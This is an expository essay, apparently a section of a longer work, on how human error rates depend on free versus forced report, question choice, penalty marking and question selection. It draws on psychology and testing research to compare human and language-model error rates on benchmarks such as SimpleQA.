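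The experiments used small groups of students at one university, with 17 to 19 in each condition of the first experiment. The exact percentages probably wouldn't hold for pharmacists or lawyers answering questions about their own work. The general result is better supported. In *Metacognitive Control of Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat review later experiments and conclude that people can usually improve their accuracy substantially by declining to answer, often while losing fairly few right answers, unless someone has deliberately misled them.

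### A dispute over how to measure caution

The psychologist Philip Higham accepted that people choose strategically which questions to answer, but proposed a different way of measuring how they do it. His 2007 paper, *No Special K!*, used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two states of the world apart from how cautiously they respond (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). In Higham's version, the two states are whether a person's own candidate answer is right or wrong.

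The method needs the hit rate, which is the share of right candidates that the person reports, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of wrong candidates that the person reports. In Koriat and Goldsmith's recall test with the moderate penalty, these were roughly 80 and 20 percent. The method then assumes that how right the candidates feel follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for right candidates and one for wrong ones. Rates of 80 and 20 percent put the centres of the curves about 1.7 standard deviations apart. A larger gap means better monitoring. Someone with the same gap but a stricter threshold for reporting would have lower hit and false-alarm rates.

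Higham tested this approach on questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Wrong answers lost either 0.25 or 4 points. If a right answer earned one point, the best confidence thresholds for answering were 0.2 and 0.8, respectively. Participants also gave their best guesses on the questions they had left blank, so Higham could mark the answers they had withheld as well. The results did not fit the assumption behind the usual penalty for wrong answers in multiple-choice exams, that a person either knows the answer or guesses blindly. The overlapping bell curves fitted better.

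People can therefore have partial knowledge of questions they leave blank. Koriat and Goldsmith's recognition test also suggests this, because roughly a third of the answers that students withheld under the moderate penalty were right, compared with the fifth expected from blind guessing among five options. As a result, an analyst who fills in a person's blanks with random guesses will overestimate how often that person would have been wrong.

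Higham disagrees with Koriat and Goldsmith about what a change in behaviour means. Koriat and Goldsmith estimate a person's threshold from their confidence ratings. Higham objected that people may start using the rating scale differently without feeling any more or less sure. Goldsmith (2011), in *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures?*, replied that Higham's measures have a more serious weakness. For example, misleading information after a crime can make a witness surer of wrong answers, and a researcher who took signal detection measures at face value would conclude that the witness had become more willing to take risks.

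One of Higham's own results illustrates the problem. On Koriat and Goldsmith's measure, students who were told whether their answers were right appeared to have lowered their thresholds. Higham thought they had only changed how they used the confidence scale. Goldsmith found it more plausible that the feedback had made them less confident, and that they had lowered their thresholds to keep answering a reasonable number of questions. The data needed to decide between the two explanations, such as average confidence, were not available.

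The dispute doesn't change the error rates. Both methods use the forced score to measure what people can retrieve, and both need the forced answers to judge how well people choose which questions to answer. The dispute matters for explaining why a person or a model has begun to answer more questions, because more confidence and more willingness to take risks can produce the same pattern of answered and declined questions.

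People can also withhold too many answers. Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo (2013), in *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way*, describe a psychology course in which students withheld 25 percent of their exam answers when withholding 10 percent would have given them the best marks. This caution lowers a person's error rate per answer given, but also reduces the number of right answers they give.

### Giving a vaguer answer

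Instead of declining, people can also avoid an error by giving a less precise answer. A witness who isn't sure that a car passed at 5.23 p.m. can say that it passed in the late afternoon. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, extended the earlier account to cover *grain size*, which is how precise an answer is. They proposed that people give the most precise answer that still passes their confidence threshold.

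In one of their experiments, participants gave a precise and a coarse answer to each question and then chose which to submit. A right precise answer earned five points, a right coarse answer earned one, and a wrong answer of either kind cost one. If the precise answer has probability p of being right and the coarse answer has probability q, the precise one has the higher expected score when

5p − (1 − p) > q − (1 − q),

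which simplifies to p > q/3. When the coarse answer is 90 percent likely to be right, the precise one is worth submitting at anything above 30 percent. Under this rule, a sensible person will give some precise answers that are probably wrong, because the reward for precision makes up for the extra errors.

People take such rewards into account, although they tend to be more overconfident in precise answers than in coarse ones. Choosing the grain size can also hide forgetting. In a 1998 study by Ebbesen and Rienick, described in a review by Goldsmith and colleagues, people made far fewer correct statements about an event over four weeks, but about 90 percent of what they said remained correct. Someone who looked only at error per answer given would conclude that their memory had hardly changed.

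A comparison with a model therefore has to use the same required precision as well as the same questions. If people may answer "in the 1790s" but the model has to name a year, the people have an easier task even though the question is worded the same way. But marking every coarse answer wrong counts true statements as errors.

Saying that the French Revolution happened between the years 1000 and 2000 is safe but tells the listener almost nothing. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, argue that people have a minimum standard of informativeness as well as a confidence threshold, and that the two can conflict. When participants knew too little to meet both and could not decline, they tended to give fairly precise answers in which they had little confidence. When they could say "don't know", they often did, although some still gave precise answers they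 doubted.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Survey researchers have studied a more extreme case by asking people about things they could not know. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law the researchers had made up. About a third gave an opinion when the interviewer didn't mention that they could have none. When the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion, about a tenth or fewer gave one.

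Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published a similar study in the same year. They asked about real laws so obscure that almost nobody could have heard of them, such as the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978. Between a quarter and a third of people gave an opinion when the question didn't offer "don't know", and about a tenth did when it was offered.

When a question has no right answer, every substantive answer is a mistake of some kind. Error per question asked equals coverage, the share of questions answered, and error per answer given is 100 percent for anyone who answers. The only useful figure is how often people decline. In these surveys, a small change in wording cut unfounded answers by roughly two-thirds or more.

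These answers resemble model hallucination in that people responded to a plausible name as though they knew what it referred to. But an opinion about repealing a law is less specific than an invented date or citation. Respondents may also have guessed reasonably from the title, or trusted the interviewer not to ask about a law that didn't exist.

Forced confabulation is closer to hallucination because people have to make up details. In a 1998 study, Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza showed children and college students part of a film, then asked them questions about it, including some about events that had never happened. Some participants had to answer every question, guessing if necessary. A week later, participants in every age group tended to remember seeing some of the things they had made up, and children did so more than the college students.

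The experiment doesn't show how often people invent details when they are free to decline, because the instructions required them to invent some. It is most like a benchmark on which a model has to answer every question. Models also invent details when they are free to decline. Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that most benchmarks reward guessing, which would make incentives part of the cause. But the film's viewers knew they had to answer, while a model's user may see no sign of any pressure. A fair comparison would ask people and models about the same invented law, with and without a "don't know" option, and count how many in each group answered as if the law existed.

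### Advice from a model that is usually wrong

A language model can also affect whether people decline. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five online experiments with a total of 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could see answers from the language model Step 3.5 Flash.

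The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model would usually get them wrong. If the advice had been good, following it would have been sensible, and fewer "I don't know" answers would not have been a concern.

In the first experiment, people declined 36 percent of the questions when they had no AI advice and 6 percent when they could ask the live model. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used stored answers. In that experiment, the share of declined questions fell from 44 percent without advice to 3 percent with it, the largest fall in the series.

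The other three experiments also varied the stakes. In the paid conditions, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining. People could ask for the advice in Studies 2 and 3, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically. The error rates below are calculated from the reported shares of declined questions and right answers.

| | Declined, without AI → with AI | Error per question asked | Error per answer given |
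|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% → 1% | 55% → 89% | 67% → 90% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% → 2% | 46% → 81% | 58% → 82% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% → 2% | 41% → 88% | 59% → 89% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% → 8% | 32% → 76% | 55% → 83% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% → 1% | 38% → 92% | 59% → 93% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% → 7% | 34% → 79% | 55% → 85% |

People with access to the advice answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the three conditions without stakes, they answered 9.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5 percent for people without access. The advice must therefore have done more than lead people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined, and some evidently gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one. Financial stakes helped a little. In Studies 2 and 3, people with stakes asked for advice less often, and in all three studies, those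 with access to it gave more right answers when there were stakes. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

Even without AI, the people with stakes got 55 to 58 percent of their answers wrong, which loses money when a mistake costs as much as a right answer earns. As with the deceptive questions in the Haifa experiment, they would have done better to withhold many of their answers.

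Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people lower their answering threshold when a fluent answer is available, but higher confidence could also explain why people answer more. In Study 2 without stakes, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. People who are that confident can answer nearly everything without lowering their threshold. Higham and Goldsmith disagreed over the same ambiguity, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not design their experiments to resolve it.

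There are other reasons for caution. The questions were all about films, and the rate of declining without AI varied a good deal. It was lowest in Study 2, where participants rated their confidence after every answer, which the researchers suspect encouraged guessing. Nearly all the stored advice was wrong, but one of the three stored answers about the turtle was "green", which the marking key accepts. More capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often got these questions right, though they failed on the hardest one. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

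### Human baselines collected with AI to hand

Researchers compare a model's benchmark score with a human score, called the *human baseline*. If the people who supply the baseline can consult an AI model, it may no longer measure what people know or how well they judge their own knowledge. In these experiments, people with AI advice answered 92 to 99 percent of the questions on a free-report test, which made it close to a forced-report test.

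This can make people look better or worse, depending on the advice. Suppose the model under test errs on 50 percent of questions like those in Study 3. Without stakes, unaided people err on 41 percent of the questions asked and look better than the model. With the bad advice, they err on 88 percent and look much worse. Good advice would lower their error rate, and a reader might credit people with knowledge that came from the model.

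The comparison is least informative when people consult the model that researchers are testing. If people copy its answers on 80 of 100 questions, the human and model scores can differ only because of the other 20. The model could improve greatly and the gap would barely change, because the human score would improve too.

Telling participants not to ask a chatbot may not prevent this. In Study 4, people almost stopped declining even though they hadn't asked for the advice they were shown, and search engines now show AI summaries without being asked. Researchers who want an unaided baseline therefore also have to keep such summaries out of the test. If they want to know how well people do with AI help, they need to record which model people used and what it told them, and to collect answers from a similar group that had no AI help.

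## Exams in which candidates choose or skip questions

Exam boards have long had to compare people who answered different questions. Patterson (2013), in *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items*, traces the practice of letting candidates choose questions back to an Oxford examination of 1858, which set many more questions than any one candidate had to answer. The Advanced Placement programme offers college-level courses in American schools, and an earlier version of its chemistry exam told candidates to answer three of five long questions. Wainer, Wang and Thissen (1991), in *How Well Can We Equate Test Forms That Are Constructed by Examinees?*, point out that such a rule in effect creates several exams. In this case there were ten, one for each way of choosing three questions from five.

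The usual argument for choice is fairness. A student may be good at analysing historical evidence but have had a teacher who never reached the Reformation, so a compulsory question on it would partly test what the teacher covered. Patterson thinks choice is out of place in a licensing exam. Such an exam has to test the full range of skills the licence covers. A doctor, for example, must be able to stitch a wound and draw blood, so an examiner who let candidates pick one would learn too little about whether they could do the job.

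### Why examiners need the missing answers

Suppose candidates who choose question A average 14 marks out of 20, and candidates who choose question B average 11. Question B may be harder, or weaker candidates may have preferred it, or both. To put the two groups on one scale, which test statisticians call *equating*, an examiner needs to know how each group would have done on the other question.

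A compulsory section helps because it shows whether one group is generally stronger. But the examiner still has to assume that two candidates with the same compulsory score would have done equally well on question B, even though one chose it and the other avoided it. The examiner cannot test this assumption with the exam results, because they include no answers to question B from the candidates who avoided it.

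Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, conclude that examiners can allow choice only if they do extra work, including collecting answers from an unselected sample of candidates who are trying their best. They argue that choice is unfair unless the examiner can equate the questions, because candidates don't reliably perform their best when they choose. They consider equating impossible for portfolios, where students select their own work to submit and there can be as many versions of the test as students. The answers a person gives in ordinary life are closer to a portfolio than to an exam with ten versions.

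### Choosing one question and answering both

Researchers can get the missing answers by asking students which question they would rather answer and then making them answer both. Xiang-Bo Wang, Wainer and Thissen published such an experiment in 1995. In *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice*, Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018) report that 225 students said which question they preferred in each pair and then answered every question.

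In one pair, item 12 was much harder than item 11, and only 20 percent of the students, or about 45, preferred item 12. As a group, those students did far better on item 11 than on item 12, so their choice was against their own interests. The students who preferred item 11 did better on both questions than those who preferred item 12.

An examiner who saw only answers to the questions students chose would have thought item 11 easier than it was, because the stronger students chose it, and item 12 even harder than it was. In an earlier report on the experiment, *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993) concluded that a test that allows choice can be fair only when the choice is unnecessary. If two questions are equally hard for every candidate, it makes no difference which one a candidate answers. If they aren't, the examiner can't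 score candidates fairly without their answers to the questions they skipped, which the exam doesn't provide.

People seem to choose better when the options are essay topics. Patterson describes a 1997 study in which Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang had students choose between two topics and then write on both. Depending on the topic they preferred, 61 to 92 percent of students chose the one that earned them the higher mark. Random choice would have done so about half the time. These figures probably understate how well students choose, because essay marks are imprecise and a student who is equally good at both topics will seem to have chosen badly about half the time.

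In other studies, choice helped a little or not at all. For *Effects of Examinee Choice on a Test of Divergent Thinking* (1998), Powers and Bennett gave an experimental section to people taking the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. According to Patterson, those who could choose a question scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher on it than those who had to answer it. That would move an average candidate from the 50th percentile to between the 54th and the 58th. In a study of persuasive writing by Gabrielson, Gordon and Engelhard, students who could choose their topic did no better than those who couldn't.

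Education Next's *More Facts, Fewer Hopes*, a review of a book by Wainer, quotes a finding that the more candidates liked a topic, the lower they scored on their essay about it. Wang (1996), in *Understanding Psychological Processes That Underlie Examinees' Choices of Constructed Response Items*, starts from a similar result, that candidates often do worse on the more popular questions. A popular question may attract weaker candidates, so this result doesn't prove that they chose badly.

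These results weaken the assumption that people choose questions they can answer. The Haifa students in the previous section were good at deciding which answers to withhold, but they had already produced each answer and could judge how sure they felt. An exam candidate has to predict success from the wording of a question before working through it, which is harder. A pharmacist who works out a dose and then decides whether to trust it is like the Haifa students, while someone who picks a topic to talk about at dinner is closer to the exam candidate. Choosing which subjects to talk about may therefore lower a person's error rate much less than choosing which answers to give.

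### Item response theory

Most large testing programmes compare people who took different questions by means of *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that give each person an ability and each question (or "item") a difficulty. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that a person with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is

P(right) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)).

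The chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. It is 50 percent when the two are equal, 73 percent when ability is higher by 1, and 88 percent when ability is higher by 2.

Suppose Anna answers only questions of difficulty −1 and gets 27 percent of them wrong, while Ben answers only questions of difficulty +1 and gets 50 percent wrong. Anna has the lower error rate, but the formula gives her an ability of 0 and Ben an ability of 1. On questions of difficulty 0, Anna should get 50 percent wrong and Ben 27 percent. The formula adjusts for difficulty more finely than the easy and hard classes used earlier, because every question has its own difficulty.

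Question difficulties have to be estimated from data in which test-takers' sets of questions overlap. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities of correct answers unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero, and analysts usually set the average ability to 0. If people answered one set of questions and a language model answered another, with no question or test-taker in common, the analyst could make either side look better by moving one set of difficulties up or down. Even with common questions, giving each question a single difficulty assumes that questions that are hard for people are also hard for models.

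### What happens to the blanks

An analyst estimates abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit the answers people gave. The calculation usually leaves out unanswered questions. This assumes that the blanks are *ignorable*, meaning that the analyst can get sound estimates without modelling why they are blank.

Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, show that this requires the blanks to be missing at random and the choices not to depend on ability. Pena and colleagues explain that candidates must be unable to tell which questions they would get right, and strong candidates must not favour easier or harder questions than weak ones do. Anyone with some ability to monitor their own knowledge can tell at least roughly which questions they would get right, so their blanks are not missing at random.

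Koriat and Goldsmith's simulated person, who got 50 percent of questions right when answering all of them and 75 percent of the ones they chose to answer when allowed to skip, shows how large the resulting error can be. If every question has difficulty 0, the person's true ability is also 0. An analyst who ignores the blanks will estimate it as 1.1 and expect the person to get 75 percent of the whole pool right. An analyst who marks the blanks as wrong will count 41 percent of all questions as correct and estimate the ability as −0.36.

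Bradlow and Thomas also simulated 5,000 candidates and 200 questions, of which 50 were compulsory and 150 came in pairs, with candidates choosing one from each pair. When choices depended on how candidates would have done on the questions they omitted, the Rasch model made the compulsory questions look too easy and the optional ones easier still. When choices depended on ability instead, it made hard questions look too hard and easy ones too easy. They add that very little is known about how badly real candidates violate the conditions.

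The questions candidates choose can reveal a great deal about their ability. *Choosing* (Thissen and Wainer, 1992) argues that a record of which questions a candidate chose, with no answers marked, may measure proficiency as reliably as the marked exam. In *A Hierarchical Model for Accuracy and Choice on Standardized Tests* (Culpepper and Balamuta, 2015), people answered two questions and then chose one of them, under a payment scheme that encouraged sensible choices. Their choices were about as informative as their answers. If choices reveal this much, an analyst can't assume that they are unrelated to ability.

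Newer models therefore describe the choosing as well as the answering. Wang, Jin and colleagues, in *Item response models for examinee-selected items*, add a term γ for how much a person gains by choosing:

P(right) = e^(θ + γ − b) / (1 + e^(θ + γ − b)).

The simulated person above would have an ability of 0 and a γ of 1.1. But the two terms are always added together on chosen questions, so an analyst can estimate only their sum from a person's answers to those questions. To separate knowledge from skill in choosing, the analyst needs answers to some compulsory questions, or an assumption about how the two are related. A record of what someone said in everyday life may contain no answers to compulsory questions.

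Liu and Wang (2015), in *An empirical analysis of choice effects in examinee-selected items*, tested models of this kind against complete data. They gave 513 students, aged about 14, a mathematics test with two compulsory questions and seven pairs. The students said which question in each pair they preferred, then answered both. The researchers hid the answers to the questions the students hadn't preferred, fitted the models to the rest, and compared the results with those from the full data. The models with a choice term came closer to the full-data results than the standard models did. The estimated benefit from choosing rose with mathematical ability, so choice would have widened the gap between strong and weak students.

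*Non-ignorable missingness item response theory models for choice effects in examinee-selected items* (Liu and Wang, 2017) models each combination of questions that a candidate might select. This is manageable when candidates choose three questions out of five, but there are about 47 trillion ways to choose 20 questions from 50. Pena and colleagues calculate that reliable estimates would then need nearly a quadrillion candidates, over 100,000 times the world's population. They instead use data on which questions candidates tend to choose together as evidence about difficulty. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, this estimated difficulty better than the standard model did.

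All of these methods replace the assumption that blanks are ignorable with an assumption about how people choose questions. The experiment with 513 students provided the hidden answers needed to check the new assumption. Those answers are missing from an ordinary exam and from a comparison between a model and a person who answered only some of the questions.

### Skipping under penalty marking

Candidates also choose which questions to answer when an exam lets them leave questions blank and deducts marks for wrong answers. The SAT used to offer five options per question and deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, according to *a better way to fill in those missing bubbles* (2026). Under that rule, answering raises a candidate's expected score only if the chance of being right is above 20 percent. A blind guess has exactly a 20 percent chance, so it gains nothing on average. A candidate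 who can rule out one option has a 25 percent chance of guessing right and gains about 0.06 points on average. Ruling out two options raises the gain to about 0.17 points.

David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel concluded in *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) that, under this kind of marking, a rational candidate who wants the highest expected score never does better by leaving a question blank, and does worse whenever they know anything useful about it. They also noted that real candidates may misjudge what they know or want something other than the highest score. *Shut Up And Guess*, an online essay, describes a student who admitted that guessing would raise his score but refused to guess because he thought the test should record his ignorance.

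Suppose two candidates take a 60-question test under the old SAT rule. Each knows 30 answers and can rule out two of the five options on each of the other 30. One guesses on those 30 and, with average luck, gets 10 right, while the other leaves them blank.

| | Right | Wrong | Blank | Score with penalty | Score without penalty | Error per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate who guesses | 40 | 20 | 0 | 35 | 40 | 33% |
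| Candidate who skips | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0% |

The two candidates know exactly the same amount. The one who guesses gets the higher exam score, with or without the penalty, but also has a much higher error rate per answer given. Both measures depend on willingness to answer as well as knowledge, but that willingness affects them in opposite ways.

The difference matters most when some groups are more willing to guess than others. The economist Katherine Baldiga tested this in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), using practice questions from the SAT's history test. When wrong answers carried no penalty, everyone answered every question. When there was a small penalty and Baldiga described the task as an SAT, women skipped significantly more questions than men. The men and women did not differ in knowledge or confidence, and differences in attitude to risk explained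 less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions got lower scores.

A human baseline from a test that penalizes wrong answers depends partly on how readily the test-takers guessed. A group that knew just as much but guessed more readily would have a higher average score and probably a higher error rate per answer. A reader who saw only the score might think that people had improved relative to a model, while one who saw only the error rate might think they had got worse.

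Analysts can try to correct for skipping as they can for question choice, by treating the tendency to skip as a separate trait. *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* describes one such model. But candidates leave blanks for different reasons. *Impact of unanswered questions on examinees' latent traits* lists strategy, lack of knowledge, shortage of time and test anxiety among them, and a candidate who ran out of time may have known the answer. In simulations reported in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, ignoring the skipped questions gave only slightly more biased estimates than modelling them. That work concerns low-stakes tests, and the result may not hold for someone who skips six questions in ten.

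Budescu and Bar-Hillel preferred to remove the problem by counting right answers and dropping the penalty for wrong ones. Candidates then have no reason to skip a question, which makes the exam close to forced report. *Scoring and keying multiple choice tests* (2005) calls penalties for errors irrational because, it argues, better alternatives exist. Dropping the penalty is good advice for an examiner who wants to measure knowledge and can accept some lucky guesses. It suits a study of hallucination less well, because the researcher also wants to measure willingness to give a doubtful answer.

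## Question sets chosen by the researcher

Even when a test requires everyone to answer every question, the researcher still chooses which questions to include. Psychologists who study confidence argued for years about how much that choice matters, and their experiments show how much it can change a human error rate.

### Hand-picked questions and random ones

In a typical confidence experiment, people choose between two answers to a question, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants. They then say how sure they are, from 50 percent for a guess to 100 percent for certainty. *Overconfidence* is average confidence minus the percentage of right answers. By 1990 many studies had found that people were overconfident, and more so on harder sets of questions. Psychologists call this second pattern the *hard–easy effect*. Researchers usually concluded that people are poor judges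 of what they know.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed much of the overconfidence measured in studies to the choice of questions. They proposed that people who don't know an answer infer it from a cue. Someone comparing two German cities might know that only one has a football team in the Bundesliga, the top division, and guess that this city is larger. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, that guess was right for 91 percent of the pairs it applied to. A person who has learned from experience how often the cue is right will be about 91 percent sure and right about 91 percent of the time. But if a quiz contains only pairs from the other 9 percent, the same person will still be about 91 percent sure of each answer and will get every one wrong.

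Quiz writers favor such exceptions. One of the paper's examples asks whether New York or Rome is farther north. The answer is Rome, but almost everyone gets it wrong, which makes it a good quiz question. Nobody would bother to ask about Berlin and Rome. Gigerenzer and colleagues knew of no confidence study that had defined a question pool and drawn a random sample from it.

The researchers therefore drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The same students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. They had to guess when they didn't know the answer.

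| | Right | Wrong | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked general knowledge | 52.9% | 47.1% | 66.7% | 13.8 points |
| Random pairs of cities | 71.7% | 28.3% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |

Average confidence differed by 4 points between the two sets, but the error rate differed by almost 19. On the hand-picked questions, the students did little better than chance. When they said they were completely certain, they were right 72.4 percent of the time on those questions and 90.8 percent on the city questions. A model that got 35 percent of each set wrong would look better than the students on the hand-picked questions and worse on the city questions.

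The sets also differed in subject, and German students may know more about German cities. To see whether the subject explained the overconfidence, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked out 50 city questions that the students had found as difficult as the general-knowledge ones. The students were overconfident on these too, so the subject was not the cause. The check also shows how easily a researcher can produce overconfidence by taking questions on which people judged their own accuracy well and keeping only those they often missed.

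The students seem to have expected a quiz to be tricky. After each block of 50 questions, they estimated how many they had got right. On the hand-picked set, their estimates were only about one too low on average, but on the random city pairs they were about nine too low, at roughly 27 when the true number was about 36. Gigerenzer and colleagues compare them to a wine taster who can be fairly sure about each wine and still expect many mistakes over the evening, because a friend sometimes pours an untypical bottle.

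The idea that researchers should sample tasks as carefully as they sample people goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe a study he published in 1944, in which he interrupted a woman during her day and asked what was most conspicuous to her then. Brunswik admitted that the sample might not be "perfectly representative of 'life'", but thought it closer to life than any laboratory design.

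Peter Juslin, a Swedish psychologist, made a similar argument about almanacs in 1994. He attributed overconfidence to the informal way experimenters select facts from them, and found almost no overconfidence when he sampled questions at random. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000), Juslin, Winman and Olsson collected results on two-choice questions from 95 groups that had answered selected questions and 35 groups that had answered random samples. Average confidence was 73 percent for both kinds of set, but people got 64 percent of the selected questions right and 72 percent of the random ones, which means error rates of 36 and 28 percent. This gap is smaller than the one in Konstanz, but it comes from many more studies.

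### What random sampling leaves unsolved

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky replied in 1992 that the random questions had been easier. They drew pairs of American states at random and asked people which state ranked higher on some attribute. For population, average confidence was 75 percent and people were right 68 percent of the time. The other two attributes were harder, and people were right 51 percent of the time for voting rates and 49 percent for education levels. People were overconfident on all three, although nobody had picked misleading pairs.

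Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, attributes this to people focusing on how strong the evidence looks and giving too little weight to how reliable it is. An employer may be impressed by a warm letter of recommendation without asking whether its writer can be trusted. On hard questions the available evidence is often striking but unreliable, so confidence exceeds accuracy.

Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, also concluded that random sampling doesn't remove overconfidence. They cite a summary by Juslin and two colleagues of about 25 sets of results, all from randomly sampled questions. People were overconfident in all five sets where they got no more than 65 percent right, by 7 points on average, and underconfident in all four where they got more than 78 percent right, by 5 points on average. Brenner and colleagues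 add that doctors have been overconfident in diagnosing pneumonia and economists in forecasting recessions, where no experimenter had selected the cases.

In their own experiment, 39 Stanford students read a short personality profile and predicted how people with that profile had answered questions about their habits and preferences. The students' average confidence was 72.1 percent, but only 59.6 percent of their predictions were right. The researchers had chosen the questions to cover a wide range of activities and attitudes, so choosing questions with surprising answers can't easily explain the students' overconfidence.

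Part of the hard–easy effect is arithmetic. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so if people happen to do badly on a set of questions, their accuracy falls and their overconfidence rises by the same amount. The confidence scale adds to the effect. Someone who is guessing can't report less than 50 percent, so errors in using the scale can only raise their reported confidence, while errors by people who are nearly always right mostly lower it.

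Juslin and colleagues tried to remove both effects. Before correction, the trend across the 35 random samples implied about 12 points of overconfidence on a set where people get half the questions right. After both corrections, which they could apply only to the 17 samples from their own laboratory, about 3 points remained. They warn that errors can build up when corrections are combined. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out mathematically when the hard-easy effect should appear and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all cases. Greater overconfidence on a hard test is therefore weak evidence that anyone's judgment is faulty.

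The best evidence on the effect of selection comes from question sets of equal difficulty. Juslin and colleagues compared selected and random sets on which people had answered the same share correctly, about 65 percent on average. Overconfidence was 10 percentage points on the selected sets and 5 on the random ones. Some overconfidence therefore remains when researchers sample hard questions at random, but selection roughly doubles it.

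Random sampling protects against picking odd questions from a pool, but the researcher still has to choose the pool and justify it, which is the more serious difficulty for error rates. Griffin and Tversky sampled states at random but chose the attributes themselves, and the error rate was 32 percent for population and 51 percent for education. The Konstanz result likewise depends on limiting the questions to cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Those 65 cities form 2,080 pairs, and a lower limit would have added thousands of pairs of towns that few students had heard of. For this reason, Brenner and colleagues call the whole notion of a representative sample of questions "highly problematic."

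### Keeping the questions that models missed

People who build AI benchmarks have a practical reason to select hard questions, because a test that every model passes can't show which model is better. Many of them test candidate questions on existing models and keep the ones the models get wrong. This resembles using the Konstanz students' answers to pick a harder set of city pairs, except that the selection is based on models' answers.

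Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions. An old model always gets 500 right, gets 300 right half the time, and always gets the other 200 wrong, so its error rate on the whole pool is 35 percent. A newer model gets 4, 20 and 40 percent of the questions in these three groups wrong, and a person gets 30, 40 and 65 percent wrong.

A benchmark builder now gives the old model every question four times. A mild filter keeps any question the model missed at least once, which leaves all 200 questions it never gets right and about 281 of the 300 uncertain ones. A strict filter keeps only questions the model missed all four times, which leaves the same 200 and about 19 of the uncertain ones. Everyone then takes the finished test from scratch.

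| | Whole pool | Missed at least once in four | Missed all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions kept | 1,000 | 481 | 219 |
| Old model's error rate | 35% | 71% | 96% |
| Newer model's error rate | 16% | 28% | 38% |
| Person's error rate | 40% | 50% | 63% |

The old model makes fewer errors than the person on the whole pool but far more on either filtered test, although neither the model nor the person has changed. The person's error rate also rises on the filtered tests, because questions that a model gets wrong are often hard for people, but it rises less than the model's.

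The strict filter also raises the newer model's error rate, but by 22 points compared with 61 for the old model. The increase is smaller because the builder selected questions that target the old model's gaps, and the newer model doesn't share all of them. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the newer model's error rate would be about 16 percent under every filter. Models trained on similar data probably share many gaps, so the filter may raise the error rate of a successor from the same company more than that of a rival's model.

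Even on the strictest test, the old model gets a few questions right when retested, because it missed some of them by bad luck the first time. Scores on such a benchmark can therefore rise slightly soon after its release without any gain in ability.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that shouldn't change over time. The question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models and had to write a different question if all four were right. This fairly mild filter counts against OpenAI's models of that time. A second person then answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept it only if the two people agreed. This favours people, because it removes questions on which they disagreed.

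The human figure for SimpleQA, 94.4 percent, comes from a third person's answers to a random sample of 1,000 finished questions, which OpenAI collected to check the answer key. Everyone who answered could search the web, so the figure measures how reliably one careful person can look up facts that two others have already found, and is weak evidence of what people know. Models answering from memory got fewer than half the questions right at the time, but systems with web search were scoring above 90 percent by 2025. Nobody seems to have measured how people do without the web, and on questions this obscure most would presumably have to guess or say they didn't know.

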